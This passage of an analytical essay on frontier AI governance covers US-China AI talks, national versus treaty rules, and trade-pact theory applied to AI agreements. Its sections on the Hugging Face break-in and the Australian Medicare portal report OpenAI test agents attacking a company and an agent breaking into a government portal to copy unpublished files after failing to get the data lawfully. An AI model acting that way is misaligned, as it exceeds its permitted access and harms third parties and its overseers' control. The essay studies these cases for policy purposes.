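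Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. When reporters asked him about divisions in his administration over China, he said he would not want to insult the country just before visiting it.

News reports on the meeting seemed to contradict each other. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, suggested that they had moved apart.

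The Chinese government's account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), supports a weaker version of the first report. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This is a wish for cooperation rather than an agreed rule. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan, but for their relationship as a whole.

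The White House had published no account when the first reports appeared, so the American position is based here on officials' spoken remarks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date. At the APEC summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two positions are compatible, because discussing rules with China does not require accepting rules from a global body.

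China wants the talks to extend to global rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 16 November, a foreign ministry spokesperson was asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries and said that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles on AI, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

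After the summit, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. The Korea Times had earlier taken the White House's reference to an exchange "by November" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that reading is right, the two governments kept their promise, but the technical talks on incidents and testing may not have happened yet.

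### Which steps were reciprocal

Keohane's two parts, contingency and equivalence, separate the steps fairly clearly.

| Step | What each side gave | Reciprocal? |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts agreed in September | Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction | Yes. The amounts match and either side can withdraw |
| AI dialogue | Officials' time | Yes, but neither loses much if it stops |
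| Incident channel | A promise to set one up | Not yet, because no known duty to report exists |
| Exchange of testing practice | An American expectation | Not yet |
| Human control of military AI | The same promise, according to Bessent | Equal in form, but neither has said how it would check |
| US chip rule of 16 November | A US restriction and a Chinese threat to respond | China's threat was contingent, but on trade conduct and not on AI safety |

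The trade truce between the US and China is the best evidence here for reciprocity. In 2025 the two countries raised tariffs against each other and China restricted exports of rare earths. Since then each has held back some of its trade measures while the other does the same, and no third state enforces the arrangement. In September they extended the truce by two months, so it now runs until January. The short extensions keep each side's restraint conditional, but they also give companies little certainty.

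Neither side has publicly made any of this restraint depend on how the other tests or secures its models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the issues separate, with a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls and access to American models. Leaving these out would probably protect the talks from the chip dispute, but it would also remove two of the few things either side could withhold if the other broke a safety promise. This approach therefore suits an exchange of advice better than a binding rule.

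The incident channel is the easiest place to start, because each side would give the other warnings and could stop giving them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own leading companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) found that neither government yet had institutions with both the technical skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. Without a federal reporting duty, Washington might learn of an incident too late to give Beijing the prompt warning it had promised.

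## The case for national rules and no binding international ones for now

A government cannot pass a warning to other governments if its own companies were never required to report the danger. Some people conclude that each country should have working rules at home before it signs a binding international agreement. Others oppose such an agreement because it could slow the country that is ahead, or because nobody yet knows which rules work.

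The main strength of this position is that a country can correct its own law faster than many countries can correct a treaty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many early rules used a threshold to determine which models they covered. Many of those thresholds would not have covered the reasoning models that developers released later, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. A legislature could amend such a law within a year. If fifty countries had put the threshold in a treaty, all of them would have had to agree on the correction, unless the treaty had a clause like the one that lets ozone treaty members tighten limits by vote.

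### Washington's case for keeping its lead

In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. President Trump responded at the UN on 22 September by rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

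He gave several reasons that month:

- He expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and doesn't want to stifle its growth, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports.
- He sees a contest with China that one side will win. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote the day before the speech, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.
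- He doubts the warnings. He told the UN that the people who say AI will kill everyone had said the same about global warming.
- He thinks the United States can watch the technology itself, through the Justice Department.

On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said it led China by a year or more, CBS News reported. In November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation. He called AI "almost completely good" but acknowledged that its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

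A stronger argument for his position is that the United States could give up part of its lead in return for a promise it couldn't check. American laboratories work in a country with a free press and courts that can order them to produce documents, so China would probably find out if they broke an agreement. The United States would have more trouble detecting a secret Chinese training run.

But a country with a long lead can test its models and still keep most of that lead, as Krasner's reasoning implies. Trump's estimate therefore gives him a reason to keep model weights secret and to refuse a long pause, but little reason to refuse a short test. Reporting incidents to other governments would barely affect the lead.

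### Working rules at home first

Ball, an American policy researcher, accepts that AI may one day need global governance but sees no way to establish it now, because the United States and China are in conflict over too many other issues. He also thinks each country has a right to decide how to use AI, within very wide limits, and he doubts that anyone could enforce those limits without monitoring AI use worldwide.

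He would build a domestic system that other countries could copy:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which then audits it every year.
3. In return, people harmed by someone who misused the developer's model can't sue the developer for damages.
4. If a private body neglects its work, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses this protection.

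The last step is meant to stop developers from all joining the most lenient body. If two developers join a lax body and one causes a disaster, the other could lose its protection too.

The protection under Ball's scheme would not cover reckless developers or harm from a model that escapes its developer's systems, so Hugging Face could probably still sue OpenAI over the July break-in.

Ball thinks private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments can. For example, the United States and Japan could license the same auditor, so a developer would need only one audit for both countries. This seems a practical way to share rules without a treaty. It would be much harder with China, which is unlikely to let a foreign auditor into its leading laboratories.

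Putting domestic rules first lets a government keep postponing international ones by saying its own are not ready. Congress still has not passed a frontier AI statute, and opponents of one often argue that it would help China. Ball answers that chances for international cooperation may be brief, and that the United States is more likely to seize one if its own system already works. This is a good reason to start at home, but other countries still wouldn't know how long they will have to wait.

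### Networks now, or a treaty after a crisis

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call it "premature" to consolidate AI governance in one global body. They prefer many overlapping groups of governments, companies and experts, and compare this to the internet, which has no central governing body. If one group stalls, the others can carry on, and groups that try different methods can learn from each other's failures.

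This is an argument against central control more than for purely national rules. Kerry and colleagues say that domestic governance alone is not enough, and they want countries to align how they identify and reduce risks. They also think agreement on some subjects depends on particular states. For example, they expect no wider consensus on military AI until the United States and China agree.

The comparison with the internet is less reassuring on security because, as Kerry and colleagues acknowledge, engineers had to add security and privacy protections to it later. Doing the same with models that can break into computers by themselves would be riskier. Regulators in a network also learn only from the failures they hear about, so they need companies to report them.

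Chatham House, a research institute in London, is more pessimistic. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential weights and training methods. Regulators are also short of money. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. It concludes that lasting governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing would hurt governments more than working together.

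The Chernobyl disaster is a precedent for this. Soviet authorities announced the April 1986 accident two days after it happened, and only after a Swedish power station had detected radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents that may affect other countries. The negotiators had guidelines on such notices to work from, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. So even if governments will sign an AI treaty only after a crisis, they have good reason to draft one beforehand. Waiting for a crisis is also risky because the first one may leave them unable to respond.

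### If each side drops its rules

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them:

- **A lead will last.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
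- **Rules slow developers down a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that some companies say good governance speeds up their work.
- **Racing without safeguards makes a country safer.** He expects more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

An example with invented numbers shows how two countries could both end up worse off. Suppose a country that drops its rules gains 3 points of advantage, its rival loses 3, and both become 2 points less safe.

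| Who drops the rules | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | +1 | −5 |
| Only the second | −5 | +1 |
| Both | −4 | −4 |

Each country does 1 point better by dropping its rules, whatever the other does. When both drop them, the advantages cancel out and both are less safe. Neither country would keep its rules here without an agreement between them.

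The result changes if a lead disappears within months, as Abiri believes. If the advantage is worth only 1 point, a country that drops its rules loses 1 point overall, whatever its rival does, so both would keep their rules without an agreement. Abiri's argument is therefore a strong one for having rules, but it doesn't show that countries need a treaty. They need one most when a lead lasts long enough to be worth taking risks for.

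How long a lead lasts is disputed. Trump's estimate of a year or more seems to conflict with Abiri's figures, but those figures date from 2025 at the latest, and a performance gap can't be converted directly into months. Abiri's evidence that rules help innovation is indirect, since much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. His point about security is harder to rebut, because a model that escapes during a rushed test can harm the country in the lead.

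### Developers who want a slower pace

Xinhua reported in September that several American industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown because they feared that AI might improve itself or escape human control.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out one plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that step, according to the news agency ANI.

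These calls undermine Trump's suggestion that people want to stop American progress because the country is ahead. Sceptics can reply that a slower pace suits companies that already lead. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised only to let in evaluators, the step that does least harm to their competitive position. A laboratory can do that while working at full speed, but it falls behind if it slows down alone.

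The companies would also need help from Washington to coordinate. Ball warns that developers risk breaking competition law even by sharing safety information, and an agreement to slow down would probably be riskier. Congress could exempt American companies, but their agreement would not bind Chinese ones. National law could therefore support a modest slowdown while the American lead is comfortable, but probably not a long one.

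### The Hugging Face break-in

During a test of OpenAI's models, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI later reported that it had concluded on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

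Both companies are based in the United States, so they could deal with each other directly and American courts could settle a dispute between them. A treaty would probably have added little to the immediate response. But the incident led developers to look for similar cases elsewhere, and OpenAI found one involving an Australian site. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no such cases.

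### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

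| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI safety institute learn of it | 92 |

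A duty to report would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI couldn't report what it hadn't noticed. It needed to monitor its agents better. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the next 29 days. Australia was largely responsible for the last nine, since OpenAI's email went to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day.

OpenAI has since become faster at reporting incidents without a new law. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the committee in October that the company now monitors tests in real time, which he said had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another unauthorised access, Infobae reports. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the incidents and for the company's response. The faster warning supports the view that companies can improve before governments agree on anything. But OpenAI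 and Anthropic both told parliament that they decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents and would welcome being required to disclose them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

Australian law covered very little of this incident. The agent broke no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting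 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties, but it does not expect to introduce the law in parliament until 2027.

Even that law would leave Australia dependent on others for some things.

| Task | Can Australia do it alone? |
|---|---|
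| Secure the portal and watch the inbox | Yes |
| Require prompt notice from companies that do business in Australia | Yes, once it passes a law |
| Inspect test systems and records in the United States | Only if the company agrees or American authorities help |
| Make American developers isolate their tests | Only indirectly, for example by restricting access to its market |
| Get notice from a developer with no business in Australia | Not reliably |

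Governments could cover part of this gap without a treaty by exchanging contact details for a staffed office in each country and agreeing to forward any report that concerns another. That would suit the kind of network that Kerry and colleagues describe. California's law already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but neither that requirement nor the channel that Washington and Beijing have promised each other would by itself get a warning to Australia.

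National law is harder to rely on for preventing the next break-in. The US government is best placed to make OpenAI isolate its tests, but the damage may fall on Australians, who have no vote in American elections. Washington may still act because the same agents can attack American sites, though it has less reason to require precautions that mainly protect other countries.

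## Whether partial agreements have led to global ones

If Australia and a few other governments agreed to forward incident reports to one another, the arrangement might spread until it covered everyone, or it might satisfy its members so well that they lost interest in anything larger. Trade economists have argued about both possibilities since the early 1990s. They now have formal models of each, the record of eight completed global trade rounds and a good deal of tariff data, but the evidence is mixed.

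### How a leading country chooses whom to ask first

Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007), in *Negotiating free trade*, modelled a leading country that can bargain with two others together or one after the other. It leads only in that it makes the proposals. The other two can accept or refuse, but they can't make counter-offers.

- If L bargains with both at once, it offers M and N places in a single pact. If either refuses, nobody signs anything.
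- If L bargains in sequence, it first offers a pact to one of them, and a refusal ends the talks. If that country accepts, L then offers the other one a place. If the other refuses, the first pact stands without it.

L can offer the others something in return for joining, such as concessions on unrelated subjects. It can't later reduce what it promised the country that joined first. M and N accept any offer that leaves them no worse off than refusing would.

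When L bargains with M and N at once, N can refuse and keep what it had before. Once L has signed with M, refusing leaves N outside an existing pact, and Aghion and colleagues show that this pact can leave N better or worse off than before. N's exporters lose if the pact diverts trade to M. But if the pact makes a product cheaper in L and people there buy more of it, N may sell its own exports at a higher price.

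Suppose that each country has 10 points without any pact, and that the three would have 45 points between them if all joined one. If L bargains with both at once, it gives M and N 10 each and keeps 25. If it signs with M first, it still pays M 10, but what it must offer N depends on the effect of the first pact:

- If the pact has cut N's points from 10 to 6, N will join for 6. L keeps 45 − 10 − 6 = 29, so it prefers to bargain in sequence.
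- If the pact has raised N's points to 13, N won't join for less than 13. L keeps only 22 and would have done better by bargaining with both at once.

L could also start with N, and then it matters what M would have outside a pact between L and N.

| M's points if left out | N's points if left out | L keeps: both at once | L keeps: M first | L keeps: N first | L's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
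| 10 | 6 | 25 | 29 | 25 | M first |
| 10 | 13 | 25 | 22 | 25 | Both at once or N first |
| 13 | 13 | 25 | 22 | 22 | Both at once |
| 6 | 13 | 25 | 22 | 29 | N first |

L bargains last with whichever country, M or N, would lose more from being left out of a first pact. It strictly prefers to bargain with both at once only if each would gain from being left out.

In the first row, N joins the global pact and gets 6 points, although it had 10 before anyone negotiated. A rule that made L bargain with both other countries at once would move 4 points from L back to N. All three countries would still sign, as they do in every row, because the pact's 45 points are more than their total under any other arrangement, and L keeps whatever the others don't need. Aghion and colleagues prove that this holds generally under their rules.

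### When the order decides the outcome

If governments care more about their companies' profits than about their consumers, a global pact may not give them the largest combined payoff. Aghion and colleagues found that partial pacts can then either make global free trade possible or prevent it. The table shows one case of each, using invented numbers that meet the paper's conditions. In both cases, a pact between L and N would give those two 21 points and leave M with 10, so L does best to start with M.

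| | Partial pacts help | Partial pacts hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Each country without a pact | 10 | 10 |
| L and M together, if only they sign | 21 | 26 |
| N, if only L and M sign | 6 | 13 |
| All three together in a global pact | 28 | 33 |
| L keeps: both at once | 8 | 13 |
| L keeps: M only | 11 | 16 |
| L keeps: M, then N | 12 | 10 |
| Result if the rules allow partial pacts | Global pact | L and M only |
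| Result if the rules forbid them | No pact | Global pact |

In the first case, L would get only 8 points by bargaining with both at once, so it would prefer no pact, which leaves it with 10. If L signs with M first, N's position worsens and N accepts 6 points to join, which leaves L with 12. Free trade therefore becomes global only because L could start with a partial pact. The governments' combined points fall from 30 to 28, but the people of all three countries may still be better off, since these governments count profits but not shoppers' savings.

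In the second case, N does well outside the pact, and L would have to give up too much to bring it in. L signs with M, keeps 16 points and stops there. If the rules forbade partial pacts, L would accept a global one, because the 13 points it would get are more than the 10 it has without a pact.

In this model, a partial pact can make a global one possible only if it hurts at least one of the countries it might leave out. If outsiders gain instead, the leader is more likely to stop after the first pact. Aghion and colleagues also tried a version in which the leader can turn to the other country after one refuses. In that version, as long as a global pact gives the largest total payoff, partial pacts can prevent it but never make it possible.

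Real trade pacts have mostly hurt outsiders, according to the studies that Aghion and colleagues cite. One found that Mercosur, a pact between Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, lowered the prices that American and Japanese exporters received. But such studies may be misleading, because economists may rarely observe first pacts that would help outsiders. In those cases, a leading country has reason to bargain with everyone at once instead.

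### Whether regional pacts set off the global rounds

Some supporters of regional pacts credit them with starting or finishing the major global trade rounds. In the usual account, Europe or North America formed a pact, outsiders worried about losing sales, and a global negotiation followed. The dates fit fairly well, but the evidence that the pacts caused the rounds is uneven.

The evidence that partial agreements led to global talks is strongest for the first two cases. In 1958, the six founders of the European Economic Community began to build a customs union, with a common tariff on imports from outside. GATT required them to compensate other members wherever the common tariff was higher than a rate one of the six had already promised. The first part of the Dillon Round, which opened in 1960, dealt with these claims, so it would not have happened without the customs union.

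The Kennedy Round of trade talks, which began in 1964, followed a 1962 American law that let the president halve most tariffs. He could also abolish tariffs on goods for which the United States and the European Community together supplied at least 80% of the non-communist world's exports. The administration had argued that American farmers and manufacturers would otherwise lose sales in Europe. It also wanted to strengthen the Atlantic alliance, but the people who launched the round gave the Community's trade pact as a reason at the time and wrote it into the law.

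The case that the European Community's enlargement led to the Tokyo Round is weaker. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community in January 1973, and ministers opened the round that September. But Philip Trezise of the Brookings Institution says governments needed a round with a wider agenda because tariffs had fallen so far by the end of the Kennedy Round that other barriers to trade stood out. The United States had also obtained promises of new talks from the Community and Japan in early 1972, after the 1971 dollar crisis. British entry was already likely by then and may have made the United States more eager for talks, but the round could easily have happened without it.

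North American trade pacts can't have started the Uruguay Round of global trade talks, which opened in 1986, because the United States and Canada didn't sign their agreement until 1988. Some of the pressure to open the talks came from smaller economies, such as Australia, New Zealand, Colombia and Thailand.

Supporters of regional trade pacts claim that these pacts helped to finish the Uruguay Round of global trade talks, which had missed its 1990 deadline. The US House of Representatives approved the North American Free Trade Agreement on 17 November 1993, and three days later APEC's leaders held their first summit, near Seattle. Negotiators settled the round on 15 December. Fred Bergsten, an American economist who chaired an advisory group for APEC, later said European officials had told him that the summit showed Washington had an alternative to the round and they did not. His account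 is useful evidence, though he was an advocate of APEC. Negotiators had another reason to finish by 15 December, which was the last day President Clinton could notify Congress of a deal under his negotiating authority. The United States and Europe had also narrowed their dispute over farm subsidies a year earlier.

The number of trade pacts rose from about 100 in 1990 to nearly 400 some 25 years later, yet the Doha Round of global trade talks remained stuck. This suggests that having more pacts isn't enough to complete a global negotiation, though it doesn't prove that the pacts obstructed the talks.

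Trezise also says that the United States initiated every GATT round up to the time he was writing. If so, a change of attitude in Washington could explain both a new pact and a new round, even if neither caused the other. Rounds can also influence pacts. After the Uruguay Round, the United States was more likely to give its pact partners duty-free access for goods on which it had just made its deepest tariff cuts for everyone.

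The order of events alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A rule linking the pact to the talks can distinguish between them, as it did in the Dillon Round, and so can records of what negotiators said before they knew the outcome. A statistical test of whether pacts make rounds more likely would need many rounds, with and without a preceding pact, but *The Clash of Liberalizations* (Karacaovali and Limão 2008) points out that rounds are too infrequent for this to be easy. Karacaovali, Limão and others therefore compared thousands of products to see whether a country that lets one partner sell a product duty-free later becomes more or less willing to lower its tariff on that product for everyone else.

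### Two studies of tariffs on outsiders

The two leading studies reached opposite conclusions, though both measured the nondiscriminatory tariff, which a country charges on imports from WTO members that have no separate trade agreement with it.

*Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (Limão, 2006) compared US tariff cuts in the Uruguay Round on products that at least one partner could export to the United States on preferential terms with cuts on other products in the same industry. Limão accounted for the concessions that other countries made in return, and for the possibility that the United States gave preferences on products it already meant to protect. He concluded that the United States would have cut the affected tariffs about twice as much without its preferential agreements. For example, if it cut the tariff on an ordinary product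 from 6% to 4%, it would cut the tariff on a similar product with a preference only to 5%.

Karacaovali and Limão found much the same for the EU. The EU cut tariffs almost twice as much on products outside its preferential agreements as on products inside them. The agreements left tariffs about 1.4 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been, on products whose average tariff was 4.7%. They found no such effect when a country joined the EU. Their explanation is that the EU can compensate a full member with money if lower tariffs on outsiders make that member's privileges less valuable.

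Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, studied ten Latin American countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001. Their basic equation was roughly

change in the tariff on outsiders = country's general trend that year + industry's own trend in that country + *β* × change in the tariff on partners the year before.

The two trends control for governments that were opening up to everybody and industries that were always hard to open. If *β* is positive, countries that cut tariffs for partners later cut them for outsiders too. Estevadeordal and colleagues found that *β* was a little above 0.2 in free trade areas, whose members each set their own tariffs on outsiders, but found no clear effect in customs unions. With a *β* of that size, a country that abolished a 15% tariff for a partner would tend to lower its tariff on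 outsiders by more than three percentage points.

They had three reasons to think that the first cut caused the second:

- If some unrelated pressure had lowered both tariffs, it should have done so in customs unions as well.
- Countries cut tariffs on outsiders more in industries where they already imported a lot from their partners. Theory predicts this, because a country that gives up the tariff on a large volume of imports loses more revenue.
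- The result held when they predicted each country's preferential cuts from its partners' cuts in the same industry. The partners' cuts are less likely to reflect pressures inside the country itself.

### Why the studies disagree

Estevadeordal and colleagues suggest three differences. The first is how high the tariffs were to begin with. In the bicycle example, country A charged 20% on C's bicycles after freeing trade with B, so its shoppers switched to B's and A lost $10 on each. If A then lowers its tariff on C to 10%, C's bicycle costs $99, compared with $100 for B's. Shoppers switch back and save $1 per bicycle, while A's treasury collects $9 in tariffs on each, so A recovers the full $10. If A had charged only 5% from the start, C's bicycle would have cost $94.50, shoppers would never have switched to B's, and A would have had no such loss to recover. American and European tariffs averaged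 about 7% or 8% before the Uruguay Round, about half the Latin American average.

The preferences also differed in purpose. Latin American governments mostly exchanged access to each other's markets, while the United States and the EU often gave access in return for help with something else, such as drug control or labour standards. Limão (2006), in *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block*, showed why this makes global tariff cuts less attractive to them. If a partner fights drug trafficking to keep its duty-free access and the United States then abolishes the tariff for everyone, the partner no longer has an advantage to protect, so it has less reason to keep helping.

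The third difference is that Limão measured tariff cuts the United States negotiated in a global round, whereas the Latin American countries lowered their tariffs voluntarily, usually well below the ceilings they had promised in the WTO. A government could willingly cut its own tariffs and still be reluctant to make concessions in WTO negotiations. The Latin American result is therefore evidence that pacts can go with more open trade, but not that they make global agreements easier to reach.

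The answer also depends on what counts as protection. Bown and Tovar (2016), in *Preferential Liberalization, Antidumping, and Safeguards*, re-examined Argentina and Brazil and counted two more kinds of barrier, both of which governments can impose at short notice. Antidumping duties are extra charges on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap, and safeguards are temporary limits on a surge of imports. From 1990 to 1994, when Mercosur was only a free trade area, tariffs alone gave the same encouraging result as before, but the result disappeared once Bown and Tovar included the other barriers. For the years from 1995, when Mercosur was becoming a customs union, they found that preferences went with more protection against outsiders. Of the 215 antidumping investigations Argentina opened between 1990 and 2001, 50 were against Brazil, its Mercosur partner.

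The average result for all ten countries is also fragile, because it loses statistical significance when the calculation accounts for pressures that affect an industry in every country in the same year. An effect remains, though, for products whose tariffs started above average.

The two findings can be reconciled. Pacts seem to encourage openness where members would lose a lot by excluding outsiders, and to discourage it where barriers are already low or where members grant access in exchange for something else. For global agreements, the evidence that pacts obstruct them is somewhat stronger, because it comes from an actual negotiating round and from the two largest parties to it.

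### What carries over to frontier AI

Aghion and colleagues wrote about trade, so applying their results to AI is an inference. They mention that environmental agreements benefit outsiders, and an AI safety agreement probably would too. China's position outside a US-EU agreement would then resemble N's when N had 13 points. If the EU would gain in the same way from a US-China agreement, then in the model the United States does better by bargaining with both at once. The model also implies that a partial agreement would not make a global one possible.

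This changes if members get something that outsiders lack. Suppose China gains 3 points from safer American and European models but loses 7 because the United States and the EU stop admitting models that haven't passed one of their tests. It now has 10 + 3 − 7 = 6 points and would join for less than it would have wanted at the start. In general, beginning with some states is worthwhile only if an outsider loses more from exclusion than it gains from the added safety. If Chinese developers sold mostly at home and China lost only 2 points from exclusion, it would have 11 and be content to stay out.

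Starting with a partial agreement puts pressure on the outsider. In the model, the outsider can only accept or refuse, but China could also withhold minerals or form its own agreement. An American negotiator should therefore expect to gain less from the tactic than L does in the model.

The tariff studies also suggest, though this too is an inference, that members of an agreement are more likely to admit outsiders if excluding them is expensive. European companies that had to give up a cheap Chinese model for a more expensive British one would have a reason to ask Brussels to recognise Chinese tests, but they would have little reason to ask if the two models were equally good and cost the same.

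An agreement may be harder to widen if it rewards its members with access to chips. Suppose the US gave its partners easier access to advanced chips in return for strict security at their data centres. If it then sold the same chips to everyone, the partners would lose their advantage and some of their reason to keep paying for the security. Limão described the same problem with lower tariffs offered in return for cooperation on drug control.

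Bown and Tovar's result is a reason not to judge a bloc's openness by its formal commitments alone. A bloc might formally accept foreign safety tests but then delay approvals or add new demands about where data is stored, making it less open than its formal acceptance implied.

### The AI summits and the network of institutes

The closest things to partial agreements on frontier AI so far are the declarations from the summit series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

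| Summit | Governments that signed | US | China | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To work together on identifying frontier risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | To make AI inclusive and sustainable |
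| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | To spread AI's benefits, through voluntary projects |

The number of signatories almost tripled, but the commitments on frontier safety did not grow. The most specific ones came from Seoul. Ministers there promised to work towards shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but that summit didn't produce any. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish limits on the risks they would tolerate from a model, and not to develop or release a model they couldn't keep within those limits. Four more companies joined later. In New Delhi, developers made different voluntary promises, about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

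Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because it thought the text included too little on national security and global governance. The United States and China both signed in 2023 and in 2026, but neither text obliged them to change how anyone trains or tests a model. The summits gained members mainly by reducing their demands on safety and turning to subjects that more governments cared about. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended nearly the reverse, starting with a small group and strict rules.

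The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, has expanded its work but not its membership. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran joint tests to see whether different institutes would get the same results from the same model, and by mid-2025 they were also testing AI agents. When they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, it still had the same ten members and did not include China.

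The institutes' technical work therefore deepened for at least a year without attracting new members. The domino theory offers one explanation, which is that countries lose little by staying out. The network publishes much of what it learns, so a country can read the testing methods without joining, and joining doesn't open any market to its developers. Political distrust may matter as much, since the United States would probably be reluctant to let a Chinese institute examine how US tests work.

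The summits probably helped in a small way to bring about the UN panel and Global Dialogue, which came later and have far more members. António Guterres had already told the Security Council in July 2023, more than three months before the first summit at Bletchley Park, that he favoured a new UN body for AI. But that summit commissioned a scientific report on AI safety from a group chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, so the UN could draw on people and methods that the summits had brought together. Neither the summits nor the UN bodies make binding rules.

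A proper test would need an AI agreement that gives its members something valuable and leaves some countries out. Suppose the EU and Japan agreed to accept each other's safety tests for one type of model. Researchers could record how each treated Korean and Chinese tests before and after the agreement, including any delays, and compare this with types of model it didn't cover. If the EU and Japan moved faster to accept outsiders' tests for the covered type, and outsiders then joined without weakening the tests, that would support starting with some states. If they moved more slowly, or their developers lobbied to keep others out, that would support Bhagwati's fear that partial agreements hinder global ones. There may never be enough such agreements for good statistics, so it would help if governments also published their instructions to negotiators, which would show whether the first agreement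 had influenced what they sought in the next.

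## Whether rules need a leader to begin and to last

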